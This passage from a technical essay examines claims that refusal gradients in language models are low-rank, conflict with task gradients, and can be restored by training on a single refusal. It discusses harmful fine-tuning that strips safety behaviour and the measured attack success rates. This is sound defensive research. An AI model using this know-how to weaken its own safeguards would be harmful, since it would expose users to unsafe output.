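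Later work supports the main finding, with some qualifications. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) also reports that training stalls inside the dominant subspace, but finds that excluding that subspace from the start often makes training unstable at larger learning rates. According to *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations*, the dominant subspace mainly affects the curvature of the loss and does little to reduce the loss itself. A small subspace can still be enough for learning if it is chosen differently. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) describes effective training within about 300 dimensions, selected by how changes to the initial weights affect the trained ones.

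These experiments used small networks and directions of high curvature across all the weights, so they don't directly test the singular vectors of a refusal gradient. Zhang and colleagues' edit with 20 components per matrix restored refusals, which suggests that the largest components of a refusal gradient are useful for at least one big step. But a direction's large share of the gradient's energy doesn't by itself show that safety is learned or stored there.

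### Refusals begin alike

Refusals are unusually repetitive. Of the 14 sample refusals that Zhang and colleagues print from their safety set, 12 begin "I cannot", and all 14 begin with "I". This could make the gradients of different refusals similar even if the model had no internal representation of harm.

The output layer passes back an error that is a weighted sum of token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. Katz and colleagues show that the embedding of the correct token dominates this sum, with a weight of p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Two refusals that begin with the same token therefore have similar errors at that position when backpropagation starts, even if one request is about counterfeiting and the other about malware. Skip connections carry this error back to earlier layers, so it contributes to the gradient of every MLP, though the layers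 in between add errors of their own.

The similarity of the resulting weight gradients also depends on the inputs. *AlphaToken* (2026) gives the inner product of two single-token gradients as the inner product of their errors times the inner product of their inputs. Cosines multiply in the same way, so if the errors have a cosine of 0.9 and the inputs a cosine of 0.6, the gradients have a cosine of 0.54. At the first token of a reply, the inputs are already somewhat similar, because the model always reads the same chat marker when it predicts that token.

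The same reasoning applies outside safety. Database queries nearly always begin with "SELECT", and a set of arithmetic answers might all begin with "The answer is", so the gradients within each set should also point in similar directions.

Repeated wording can't fully explain why a refusal example restores safety, however. Zhang and colleagues repaired damaged Llama models with examples from several sources, including one in which the user asks to be told something bad and the reply is "I don't understand what you're asking for." That reply doesn't start with "I cannot", yet repairing the models with this example lowered the attack success rate from about 95% to zero in both Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They conclude that the meaning of a refusal matters more than its wording. But an expression of confusion doesn't mean refusal either, so the result could also come from something less specific,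 such as a general push away from compliance.

### Why the first few tokens matter most

Alignment training seems to act mainly on the opening of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Qi and colleagues, describes aligned models as differing from their base models almost only in the first few output tokens. Once a reply has begun "I cannot help with", even a base model will usually finish it as a refusal. The later tokens therefore have high probabilities and small errors, so they contribute little to the gradient.

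*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a formal version of this. If the base model tends to continue a reply in the manner it began, the alignment gradient stays concentrated on early positions throughout training, and the model's predictions at later positions barely change. Only a few of the terms δₜxₜᵀ in the sum G are then large, so the gradient has only a few large singular values.

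*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a broader reason for gradients to concentrate on early tokens. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so errors from many later tokens flow back to the early positions, while the last positions receive gradient only from their own errors. This would also be true of a summary or a proof, so if it is the main cause, utility gradients should be concentrated on early tokens too.

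The training format matters too. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess a request before it decides and replies. There, the effect of safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. The large terms in a safety gradient would presumably fall at the same positions. A low-rank gradient for short refusals could therefore come partly from training models to refuse in their first few words.

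### From a refusal direction to a low-rank gradient

The explanation most specific to refusal starts from the model's activations. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in activation space mediates refusal in many chat models. They found it by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing the activations' component along this direction suppressed refusals, and adding the direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests.

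Such a direction would help to concentrate the weight gradient if the errors pointed along it. Suppose that the loss on a refusal depends on an activation vector h only through its component along a unit vector a. By the chain rule, the error with respect to h is then a number times a. Every token position has an error of the form δₜ = cₜa, and the gradient becomes

G = a(c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ)ᵀ

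This matrix has rank one, however long the text and however varied the inputs. If only 90% of each error's squared length lies along a, but the inputs are perpendicular and equally long, the matrix is still close to rank one, with CER(1) at least 0.9.

Springer and colleagues prove more generally that if all the error vectors lie in an r-dimensional space, the gradient averaged over any number of examples has rank at most r. This lemma connects low-rank activations to low-rank weight gradients only if the activations span a small subspace and the errors lie in the same one. They assume both conditions without measuring either. But the errors can lie in a different subspace from the activations. For example, if the activations vary only along one axis and the loss is sensitive only to a second, the errors point along the second.

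The link also applies directly to only some of the weights. In each layer, the attention output matrix and the MLP down matrix write into the main stream of activations, so their errors are in the space where researchers find refusal directions. The query, key, value, up and gate matrices produce vectors in other spaces. Their errors depend on further operations that vary with the input, so inputs that share an error in the main stream don't necessarily share one at these matrices.

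The loss depends on the exact words of the refusal as well as on whether the model refuses. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the matrix of output errors has rank at least the number of contexts with different next tokens, up to one less than the vocabulary size. A refusal of 12 different words would then have 12 independent errors at the output, so its gradient is unlikely to have rank exactly one. It can still have a high CER(1) if one of the errors is much larger than the others.

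Newer work also finds more than one refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal directions can form cones of several dimensions, and *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) builds on that result. A cone contains every combination of its basis directions that uses no negative amounts. For example, two perpendicular directions on a page span the whole page as a subspace, but their cone covers only the quarter of the page between them. A cone suits refusal better than a subspace because a step along a refusal direction should encourage refusing and a step backwards should discourage it.

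Perpendicular directions in a cone don't necessarily have independent effects. If a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the sum of two components passes a threshold, removing one component changes how much of the other is needed. A researcher who tests the components one at a time could underestimate the effects of both.

The lemma allows a higher rank for a cone than for a single direction. If the errors spread evenly over five perpendicular directions, and the inputs are again perpendicular and equally long, CER(1) is 0.2 and CER(5) is 1. Five directions would still be a small subspace, and a defence such as *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* can account for them by estimating a subspace of refusal directions instead of one direction. But such a spread weakens the idea that safety gradients have a single dominant direction.

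### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Each of these causes would concentrate a refusal's gradient, so measuring more refusals can't tell them apart. Comparing refusals with an arbitrary ordinary task isn't enough either, because the answers may differ in length. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues contrast safety gradients with utility gradients. If their utility examples were worked arithmetic answers of 150 tokens and their safety examples were refusals of 15, the token bound alone could produce that contrast. Ponkshe and colleagues find safety entangled with general learning, which is another reason to make the comparison fair.

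A fair test would use utility and safety examples that match in four respects: the number of tokens, the number of examples, the amount of repeated wording, and the loss. Each would rule out a different cause:

| Possible cause | What the matched test would show |
|---|---|
| Few tokens | Ordinary replies as short as refusals have the same CER |
| Few examples | The number of large eigenvalues keeps growing as examples are added |
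| Repeated wording | Harmless replies with one fixed opening agree as closely as refusals do |
| One surprising token | The difference disappears once every token's term has equal length |
| Refusal directions in activations | Refusals in varied wording remain more concentrated than all the controls |

Matching the loss takes the most care because an aligned model gives a high probability to refusing a harmful request and a low one to refusing a harmless request. The gradients for the two refusals therefore differ in size and in which tokens contribute most. A researcher could choose examples with similar probabilities at each token, or rescale each term δₜxₜᵀ to the same norm before summing. Matching only the total loss isn't enough, because the same total can come from one surprising token or from twenty mildly surprising ones.

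The most useful control would keep the words of the refusal and change the request. For example, the question "How do I bake bread?" could get the answer "I cannot help with baking bread." Harmful requests could get a fixed and irrelevant reply, such as a library's opening hours. Together with ordinary refusals and ordinary answers, these make four groups, which separate the effect of the request from the effect of the reply. For each group, one would compute the CER of single gradients and the CER of the stack, since single gradients can have a high CER even when the examples have nothing in common.

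If the gradients for refusing to discuss bread had the same spectrum and directions as those for refusing to discuss bombs, the subspace would reflect refusal in general, or merely the words "I cannot". A developer might still want to protect it, because a model that loses those directions may stop refusing. But it would be wrong to call it a safety subspace in any stronger sense.

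## Do safety and utility gradients pull against each other?

The second claim of the hypothesis is that ordinary training pushes along the directions refusals depend on, and tends to do so in a way that weakens refusal. If it never pushed along them, it would hardly matter how few there were. The abstract of *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives no values for the negative correlation between safety and utility gradients. The cosines that other teams have published are small and differ in sign, and some don't compare a safety gradient with a utility gradient.

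### What one training step does to refusals

In the earlier two-weight example, a training step of −ηu on the task changed the safety loss by −η(s · u), where s is the safety gradient, u the utility gradient and η the learning rate. The same holds for any number of weights, because each entry of s is the slope of the safety loss in one weight. In terms of the cosine,

change in safety loss ≈ −η(s · u) = −η‖s‖‖u‖ cos(s, u)

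where ‖s‖ and ‖u‖ are the lengths of the two gradients. The same step changes the task loss by about −η‖u‖². Dividing one by the other gives a price. For each unit by which the task loss falls, the safety loss rises by −cos(s, u) × ‖s‖/‖u‖. The learning rate cancels out.

Suppose the cosine between the safety and task gradients is −0.05, both gradients have length 2, and the learning rate η is 0.01. Their inner product is −0.2, so one task step raises the safety loss by 0.002 and lowers the task loss by 0.04. A single step on the refusal would lower the safety loss by 0.04, enough to offset the increase from twenty task steps. If the lengths and the cosine stayed the same until the task loss had fallen by 1.5, the safety loss would rise by 0.075. The probability of a refusal that started at 0.36 would then fall to 0.33.

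That is far too little to make a model stop refusing. In the earlier example of a three-token refusal, the loss had to rise by 2.3 before the model would usually begin its reply differently. With a cosine of −0.05 and the same progress on the task, that rise would require a safety gradient about 31 times as long as the utility gradient. But an aligned model already gives its refusals a high probability, so its safety gradient starts out short. So either the conflict grows during training, or the measured cosine understates it, or something other than first-order conflict causes most of the drop in refusals.

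The inner product of the safety and utility gradients is the same in either order, so if a step on utility data damages safety, a step on safety data also damages general ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* addresses the damage to general ability.

The formula assumes plain gradient descent, which developers rarely use for language models. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so its first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the entries. Suppose the safety gradient is s = (1, −3) and the task gradient is u = (4, 1). Their inner product is +1, so a plain step on the task would slightly reduce the safety loss. Adam's first step lowers both weights by the same amount η, which changes the safety loss by −η(1 − 3) = +2η, an increase. The cosine between two raw gradients can therefore have the wrong sign for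 predicting whether training on the task helps or harms safety.

### How large is a cosine of −0.05?

A cosine of −0.05 corresponds to an angle of 93 degrees, which is close to perpendicular, but its magnitude is far larger than is typical for random vectors with millions of entries. The squared cosines between a unit vector and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so their average is 1/d and the typical size of a chance cosine is 1/√d. For the 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that is about 0.00024, and a cosine of −0.05 is about 200 times larger in magnitude. For a model with eight billion weights, the typical chance cosine is about 0.00001.

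The squared cosine, 0.25%, is the share of u's squared length that lies along s. To first order, removing that part of u would reduce progress on the task by only 0.25%. A developer who can estimate s well can therefore remove a small conflict with little loss of progress.

Random vectors are a poor baseline for the cosine between safety and utility gradients because real gradients are concentrated in relatively few directions. If the gradients for all kinds of text were spread evenly over the same 100 directions, two unrelated ones would typically have a cosine of about ±0.1, however many weights the model has. Gradients from the same model may also share a component unrelated to the task, such as one caused by the chat markers, which would shift the average cosine away from zero. A more useful baseline would be the cosine between the gradients for two ordinary tasks, such as arithmetic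 and translation, in the same model.

Noise distorts the cosine in the other direction. A gradient computed on a small batch is the average gradient plus noise from the choice of examples. This noise makes each vector longer but, if the batches are independent, adds nothing on average to their inner product. Suppose noise makes up 90% of the squared length of both gradients. A true cosine of −0.5 between the average gradients then appears as −0.05. During training, the noise partly cancels from step to step, while the conflict accumulates. If the average gradients are equally long, each unit of task progress would then set safety back by 0.5 units instead of 0.05. Two teams could therefore report very different cosines for the same model and task because one used larger batches.

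### Harmless and harmful training data

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) report the clearest measurements in *SafeGrad*, which presents a method for removing the conflicting part of each update. They mixed harmful answers into a user's training data in varying proportions and measured the cosine between the gradient on that data and a safety gradient. The last column below gives the values that would fall on a straight line between their two end values.

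| Harmful share of the data | Cosine | Angle | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 | 89° | 0.02 |
| 25% | −0.05 | 93° | −0.025 |
| 50% | −0.09 | 95° | −0.07 |
| 75% | −0.13 | 97° | −0.115 |
| 100% | −0.16 | 99° | −0.16 |

Much of the steady fall follows from averaging, so it is weaker evidence of a trend than it appears. The gradient on mixed data is a weighted average of the task gradient and the harmful gradient, so its inner product with the safety gradient must lie between theirs. The first and last values are therefore the informative ones. The middle values are slightly more negative than a straight line between those two would give, as one would expect if harmful examples had longer gradients.

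The last is negative because harmful answers train the model to comply with the kind of request that the safety data trains it to refuse. Suppose a model is about to begin its reply and gives "I" a probability of 0.6, "Sure" 0.2 and one other token 0.2. The error vector is (−0.4, 0.2, 0.2) for the target "I" and (0.6, −0.8, 0.2) for the target "Sure", and their cosine is −0.72. Both examples have the same request, so the output layer receives the same input in each, and its gradients at that token also have a cosine of −0.72.

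In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues go further and call the dominant safety directions "nearly opposite to the harmful gradients". The main text gives no cosine, and a cosine of −0.16 is far from −1. Both findings could be right if the opposition is strong at the first token of a reply and the rest of a long harmful answer adds gradient components unrelated to refusing.

The first value in the table, +0.02, matters more for the hypothesis because it concerns harmless data. It shows no conflict, and Yi and colleagues conclude that purely harmless data doesn't oppose the safety objective. This goes against the claim that safety and utility often conflict. But it is one number, probably for one task, since their experiments by default train Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. The table also doesn't give the layer or training step.

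Other tasks could easily differ. *Safety at One Shot* has no utility cosines, but Zhang and colleagues did measure how often three models failed to refuse harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on three harmless tasks:

| Model | Before | Arithmetic | Database queries | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 1.5% | 7.6% | 18.5% | 30.9% |
| Mistral | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 45.2% |
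| Qwen 2.5 | 12.1% | 14.5% | 27.0% | 33.9% |

The tasks rank in the same order of damage in every model, so the damage seems to depend on the tasks themselves. If gradient conflict is the cause, the safety lost per unit of task progress, multiplied by the progress made, should be lowest for arithmetic and highest for summaries. Someone could test this with nine fine-tuning runs, recording the inner products throughout. This would test the second claim much better than counting the negative cosines.

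### Conflict in individual attention heads

A cosine near zero for a whole model can hide strong conflicts inside it, because the total inner product is the sum of the inner products of the parts, and positive and negative terms can cancel. In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared safety and utility gradients in individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. For versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, they computed a safety gradient on 500 harmful requests and a utility gradient on 500 multiple-choice exam questions, then compared the two in each head's slice of the query matrix.

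Cai and colleagues' main result is that conflict is concentrated in certain heads, but their conflict score is the product of two quantities, and only the first uses the gradients. The first is (1 − cos)/2, which runs from 0 for gradients in the same direction to 1 for opposite ones. The second, estimated by switching each head off, measures how much accuracy on the exam questions depends on the head, relative to how much refusals depend on it. It can range from 0.37 to 2.72, a factor of 7.4. If the cosines lay between −0.16 and 0.16, the first quantity would range only from 0.42 to 0.58, a factor of 1.4. The ranking of heads would then mostly reflect how much they matter to the exam questions relative to refusals.

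The score does predict damage. When Cai and colleagues trained Qwen for safety using only the quarter of heads with the highest scores, its average on four tests of ability fell from 76.9 to 54.8. Training the lowest-scoring quarter reduced the average only to 73.3 and improved safety slightly more. Training a random quarter reduced it to 70.5. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of opposed gradients from that of the heads' sensitivity. Cai and colleagues say conflict alone is insufficient, since a head with opposed gradients may be redundant.

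### Selecting the weights that alignment changed most

Some harmless examples damage refusals more than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a public collection of harmless instructions and answers. Qwen 2.5 failed on 18.4% of harmful requests after training on the examples with the longest gradients, compared with 5.8% after training on examples with medium-length gradients. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 15.1% and 4.9%.

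They suspected that long gradients push a model back towards its weights before alignment. To check, they compared the gradients of 500 Dolly examples with the difference between the pretrained and the aligned weights, which they call the reversion direction. The cosine over all the weights was about 0.006.

This is not a cosine between a safety gradient and a utility gradient, because the reversion direction is the negative of a total weight update and reflects much besides safety.

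The cosine of 0.006 between the two gradients is small because most of each gradient is perpendicular to the other. Bach and colleagues instead attribute it to high dimension, in which they say vectors become nearly perpendicular "regardless of true underlying alignment". That is true only of unrelated vectors. Two vectors 60 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.5 in any number of dimensions. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, 0.006 is about 230 times the typical size of the cosine between two random vectors.

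To get larger values, they introduced TopK-Cosine. They pick a part of the model, such as one matrix in the last layer, keep only the 1,000 weights that alignment changed most, and compute the cosine on those:

| Last-layer weights | Longest gradients | Middling gradients | Correlation with gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, attention output | 0.276 | 0.244 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5, value | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.41 |
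| Llama 3.1, MLP | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1, value | −0.029 | −0.033 | 0.33 |

In the middle layers of both models, the cosines were close to zero and had no significant correlation with gradient length. The figures from 0.18 to 0.41 are correlations across examples between a gradient's length and its TopK-Cosine, not cosines. These correlations are weak, because length accounts for only 3% to 17% of the variation.

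Choosing weights by size makes the cosine larger but weakens the evidence, because it raises the chance level even more. With 1,000 coordinates, the chance level is 0.032, so the TopK-Cosine of 0.119 is less than four times chance. The appendix gives an ordinary cosine of 0.029 for the whole value matrix. That matrix has about 393,000 entries if the Qwen model has 1.5 billion parameters, as the appendix says, rather than the seven billion given in the main text. Its chance level is then 0.0016, and the ordinary cosine is 18 times chance.

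Comparing only the largest entries can also reverse the sign. Suppose the reversion direction is (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the gradient is (1, −1, −1, −1, −1). Restricting both vectors to the first coordinate, where the reversion direction is largest, gives a cosine of +1, but the full inner product is 3 − 4 = −1. The model's movement along a direction depends on the sum over all the weights, including the many that each changed a little.

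The sign of the cosine is another problem for their interpretation. Bach and colleagues use the gradient of the loss, and training moves the weights against that gradient. If the gradient has a positive cosine with the direction back to the pretrained weights, a training step therefore moves the model away from the pretrained weights. On their own definitions, the positive values for Qwen are evidence against reversion in the last layer. They have separate evidence from the models' behaviour. Training on the longest gradients brought the output probabilities closer to those of the pretrained model, though outputs can move back in this way without the weights doing the same.

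Gradient length alone could explain part of the damage. The longest gradients averaged 16.8, against 3.9 for the medium-length ones, and under plain gradient descent a utility gradient four times as long does four times the harm per step at the same cosine. The longest gradients came mostly from short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens. But in a longer run over four tasks, capping gradient length lowered the attack success rate on Qwen only from 36.7% to 31.2%, while selecting examples with medium-length gradients lowered it to 10.2%.

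### The same code with a different request

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared the gradients of individual examples. The examples asked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code, and every answer contained security flaws. In one set of 400, the user asked for ordinary code. The other set had the same answers, but the user said the flaws were for research or for testing a scanner. Other researchers had found that training on the first set makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, while training on the second doesn't.

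Giordani computed the gradients for the last layer's attention output matrix, which has 26.2 million weights. Gradients within a set tended to be similar, while those from different sets were often perpendicular or negatively correlated. Giordani takes this as a sign of opposing learning signals.

But he subtracted the average of all the gradients before computing the cosines, and that step produces opposition by itself. Suppose two sets are the same size, and every gradient is (10, 1) in the first and (10, −1) in the second. The cosine between them is 0.98, so a step on either set would help with both. Subtracting the overall average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. Whenever two sets are the same size, this subtraction leaves their averages exactly opposite.

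The negative values therefore can't show that training on one set harms the other. The data also contains no refusals, so the experiment doesn't measure a safety gradient in the sense used here. It does suggest that the request affects the gradient in a consistent way even when the replies are identical, which counts against the idea that the wording of a reply determines its gradient. Giordani cautions that structural differences between the datasets could also explain the pattern.

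### Why the measurements might disagree

The sign of the cosine between the safety and utility gradients may depend on the model and task, but the choice of safety loss can also determine it. The method of Yi and colleagues replaces the loss on a fixed refusal with a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on harmful requests have moved from those of the original model. At the start of fine-tuning, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and the cosine is undefined. After a weight change Δ, the gradient is approximately FΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix. If the first step was −ηu, where u is the utility gradient and η is the learning rate, the safety gradient becomes approximately −ηFu. Its inner product with u is then −ηuᵀFu, which is never positive.

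With the KL loss, any task that keeps pushing the model in the same direction conflicts with safety or leaves it unaffected, even if the data is harmless. This may not hold for the loss on a supplied refusal. The positive cosine for harmless data suggests that Yi and colleagues used this second loss for their table, which they present before introducing the KL loss.

The stage of training matters for a similar reason. If developers train a model on the sum of a task loss and a safety loss until the total stops falling, the two gradients must cancel at that point. Unless both are zero, their cosine is then −1, even if they pointed in similar directions at the start. This holds for any two losses, including losses on unrelated subjects such as French and algebra. Alignment training usually mixes helpful answers with refusals, so an aligned model may show some conflict between refusals and data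 resembling those helpful answers simply because its training balanced the two.

LoRA also changes the measurement. At the start of training, one of its two thin matrices is random and the other is zero, so the gradient depends on each input pattern only through a few random projections. Two gradients with the same output pattern and perpendicular input patterns have a cosine of 0 in the full matrix, but typically ±0.35 with the rank-8 LoRA that Yi and colleagues use. Averaging over 100 such matrices would reduce this to about 0.035, which is still comparable to the smaller values in their table. Repeating the measurement with several random starting matrices would show how much of each value is due to the random initialization.

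*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) compares the leading directions of a safety update with those of the model's existing weights. The largest inner product between any pair was usually below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full training. This difference shows that results from one training method may not carry over to the other, although the comparison is with existing weights rather than utility gradients.

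*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kwak, Alssum and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest reason to doubt that the conflict between safety and utility is a fixed property of a model and a task. Choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps cut unsafe responses after fine-tuning from 16% to about 5% without reducing task performance. In the first-order formula, the safety lost per unit of task progress does not depend on the learning rate. If the gradients at the start determined the damage, tuning these settings should have made little difference to safety at equal task performance. Large or poorly chosen steps probably do harm that the first-order formula leaves out, possibly through second-order drift, in which the gradients change as the weights move.

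### Average gradients and subspaces

The average utility gradient can be perpendicular to the safety gradient even when the individual utility gradients span a subspace that contains the safety gradient. Suppose the safety gradient is (1, 0) and two utility examples have gradients of (1, 2) and (−1, 2). A step on the first example helps safety and a step on the second harms it, with cosines of 0.45 and −0.45. The average of the two gradients is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the safety gradient, so a step on both examples leaves refusals unchanged to first order. Yet the two gradients span the whole plane, so the overlap between their subspace and the safety direction is 1.

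High overlap shows that two kinds of training use the same directions, but not whether they push the same way along them. Ponkshe and colleagues report that the subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour. This is hard to reconcile with the view that safety and utility simply oppose each other. Individual gradients inside a shared subspace could still conflict, though.

The claim of a negative correlation does have a precise form, because the pieces of an SVD have a sign even though subspaces don't. Write the safety gradient of one weight matrix as S = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …, where the p's are output patterns and the q's are input patterns. Reversing both p₁ and q₁ leaves the first piece unchanged, so its direction is definite. If G is the utility gradient of the same matrix, then

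S · G = σ₁(p₁ᵀGq₁) + σ₂(p₂ᵀGq₂) + …

Each term gives one component's contribution to the conflict, and a negative term means that a task step harms safety along that component. For example, suppose the singular values are 9 and 3 and the numbers in brackets are 0.1 and −0.5. The terms are then 0.9 and −1.5, which add up to −0.6. The gradients conflict overall, even though a task step improves safety along the largest component. Blocking movement along that component alone would make the conflict worse, because only the −1.5 would remain. A defence that protects only a few leading directions can work as intended only if most of the negative total comes from the first few terms.

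## Can a single example reveal the dominant safety direction?

A developer has to find a safety direction before protecting it, and the third claim of Zhang and colleagues is that one example is enough to find it. Most of the published evidence is in *Safety at One Shot*, where they destroy a model's refusals by fine-tuning and then train the damaged model on a single refusal. This one-shot recovery worked very well in their experiments, but it is less clear that it worked because the example revealed a direction.

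### Choosing the refusal

The team started with a pool of 256 harmful requests in 11 categories, mostly from a public collection of requests that people wrote to make models misbehave. They left out any request in their test sets. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat generated the refusals.

The method chooses among 256 candidate refusals by two-level optimisation. The inner level fine-tunes the damaged model on a candidate refusal. The outer level scores the repaired model by adding two KL divergences, which measure how far its output probabilities are from those of the original aligned model on harmful requests, and from those of the model fine-tuned on the user's task on that task. The method picks the refusal with the lowest sum. If refusal A scores 0.2 on harmful requests and 0.1 on the task, and refusal B scores 0.05 and 0.4, the method picks A, although B restores refusals better. Trying every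 candidate would take 256 training runs, so the method uses an approximation that needs only first derivatives.

The winning example is the earlier one about bypassing security checks. The repair trains the model on it for ten epochs, which takes only ten steps because each epoch contains a single example.

This search finds the refusal that repairs the model best. It doesn't compare gradient directions, so that refusal may not be the one whose gradient is closest to the average. The search also uses harmful data, task data and the original model, so the result depends on more information than a single example contains. But the team used the same refusal in all its main experiments, so a developer wouldn't have to repeat the search for each damaged model.

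### Recovery after harmful fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, then repaired them. They measured the ASR on 330 requests from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests:

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one-shot recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
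| Qwen 2.5 | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

Llama had no failures in 330 requests, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.9%. It recovered just as fully after being damaged with 1,000 harmful examples. The repair also worked when the harmful data included the same question used in the repair, with a harmful answer. In models that had also learned a task, task performance fell by at most 0.3 points.

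The team reports similar success with GPT-4.1, whose ASR fell from 96.4% to zero. However, they used ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, so this isn't a one-shot result.

All three open models ended up with a lower attack success rate than they had before the damage, by 7 points for Mistral. The repair therefore does more than restore a model's original behaviour. A printed reply from the repaired Llama 3.1 also suggests this. When asked about explosives, the original model declined and explained the legal and physical dangers. The repaired model apologised, declined and added "Please follow safety guidelines", which is almost the wording of the training example, so it seems to have learned a new way of refusing.

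### The same refusal in another team's experiments

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested nearly the same refusal as a baseline for their own repair method. They damaged Llama 3.1 and the newer Qwen3.5-9B with three harmful datasets and measured the safety rate, the percentage of replies to harmful requests that a classifier judged safe:

| Harmful training examples | Llama 3.1, damaged | Llama 3.1, repaired | Qwen 3.5, damaged | Qwen 3.5, repaired |
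|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 100% | 3% | 36% |
| 500 | 10% | 67% | 5% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 13% | 2% | 2% |

With 500 harmful examples mixed into the task data, the repair brought safety to only 33–47% for Llama and 7–40% for Qwen.

These results conflict with the claim that one refusal is enough however much harmful data a model has seen. Li and colleagues had a rival method to promote, and they used different harmful data, test requests and classifiers. But their version of the repair brought Llama to 100% after the mildest damage, so they probably didn't implement it badly. A likely explanation is that the repair's ten small steps can undo light damage but not heavy damage. When they trained Qwen on the 100 harmful examples for 30 epochs instead of five, the safety rate after repair fell from 36% to 23%. The three datasets also differ in content, so size may not be the only cause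 of the pattern in the table.

The repair left task accuracy within about a point in 11 of Li and colleagues' 12 settings. In the twelfth, the accuracy of a Llama model trained only on database queries fell from 81% to 19%. Li and colleagues don't explain this drop. The model may have started refusing to write queries, or it may have changed them slightly. Small changes could count as errors because Li and colleagues require the structure of a query to match, whereas Zhang and colleagues count shared words.

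### One gradient against the average

Subspace overlap is more direct evidence about the gradients' directions. Across three refusals and four models, the overlap between a single refusal's gradient and the average gradient over the safety set ranged from 0.75 to 0.94. The winning refusal scored 0.85 in Llama 2 and 0.94 in Qwen 2.5. Overlap was high in every layer and highest in the deepest ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gradient from a single refusal spans the safety subspace and closely approximates the update from the full set.

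Zhang and colleagues call all three refusals general. One request asks about security checks, and the others ask only how to do "something harmful or illegal" or how to cause damage. They give no overlap for a refusal on a specific subject, such as malware or financial advice, though these cases are the most likely to differ from the average. They also seem to have computed the gradients on aligned models, whereas the repair starts from a damaged one. Because the score ignores sign and size, even a high value does not show which way the gradients point.

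### Some refusals repair better than others

The team damaged Llama 2 with 100 harmful examples, which raised its ASR to 95.2%, and then repaired it with different types of refusal:

| Subject of the refusal | ASR after repair |
|---|---|
| General (three examples) | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.3% |
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud | 3.0% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% |
| Child abuse | 3.3% |
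| Political campaigning | 5.8% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Hate or violence | 12.4% |
| Economic harm | 12.4% |
| Tailored financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

The malware refusal was the least effective, but it still removed 83% of the failures. The sample financial request in the team's pool only asks whether to put all of one's retirement savings into cryptocurrency. If learning to refuse that question also makes a model refuse requests for weapons, the shared component may have more to do with refusing than with recognising danger.

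This much transfer is compatible with a moderate shared component as well as with a single common direction. If two refusals have gradients of equal length with cosine c, a step along the first gradient that lowers the first refusal's loss by 1 lowers the other's by c, to first order. The spectra from Guo and colleagues implied a cosine of roughly 0.37 between refusals, under simplifying assumptions, so lowering the loss on the malware refusal by 8 would lower the loss on other refusals by about 3. In the earlier three-token example, a rise of 2.3 was enough to stop the model refusing, so a fall of 3 could easily restore the refusal.

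The spread in the table is evidence against the stronger version of the claim. If all refusals pushed the model equally far in the same direction, they would all repair it equally well. But the 16.4% failure rate is 54 failures out of 330, while the best refusals had none, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The repairs could differ in direction or in how far they move the model. If the damaged model still gives a particular refusal a fairly high probability, the errors are small and the gradient is short, so ten plain gradient steps don't move the model very far. Giving every repair the same total length would remove this difference. It would also help to know which requests the repaired models still fail, since HEx-PHI divides its 330 requests evenly among the same 11 categories. If the malware-repaired model failed across all of them, the step was most likely too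 short, whereas failures concentrated in two or three would suggest that those categories need their own directions. Zhang and colleagues publish only the totals. They also seem to have tried one refusal per category, so a badly chosen example could account for a poor result.

Examples from three public datasets, including the expression of confusion described earlier, also repaired both Llama models completely. But these were the best found in a search through 10,000 examples, so they are weak evidence about a typical refusal. The category results, which average 7.4%, are better evidence.

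### More examples and larger models

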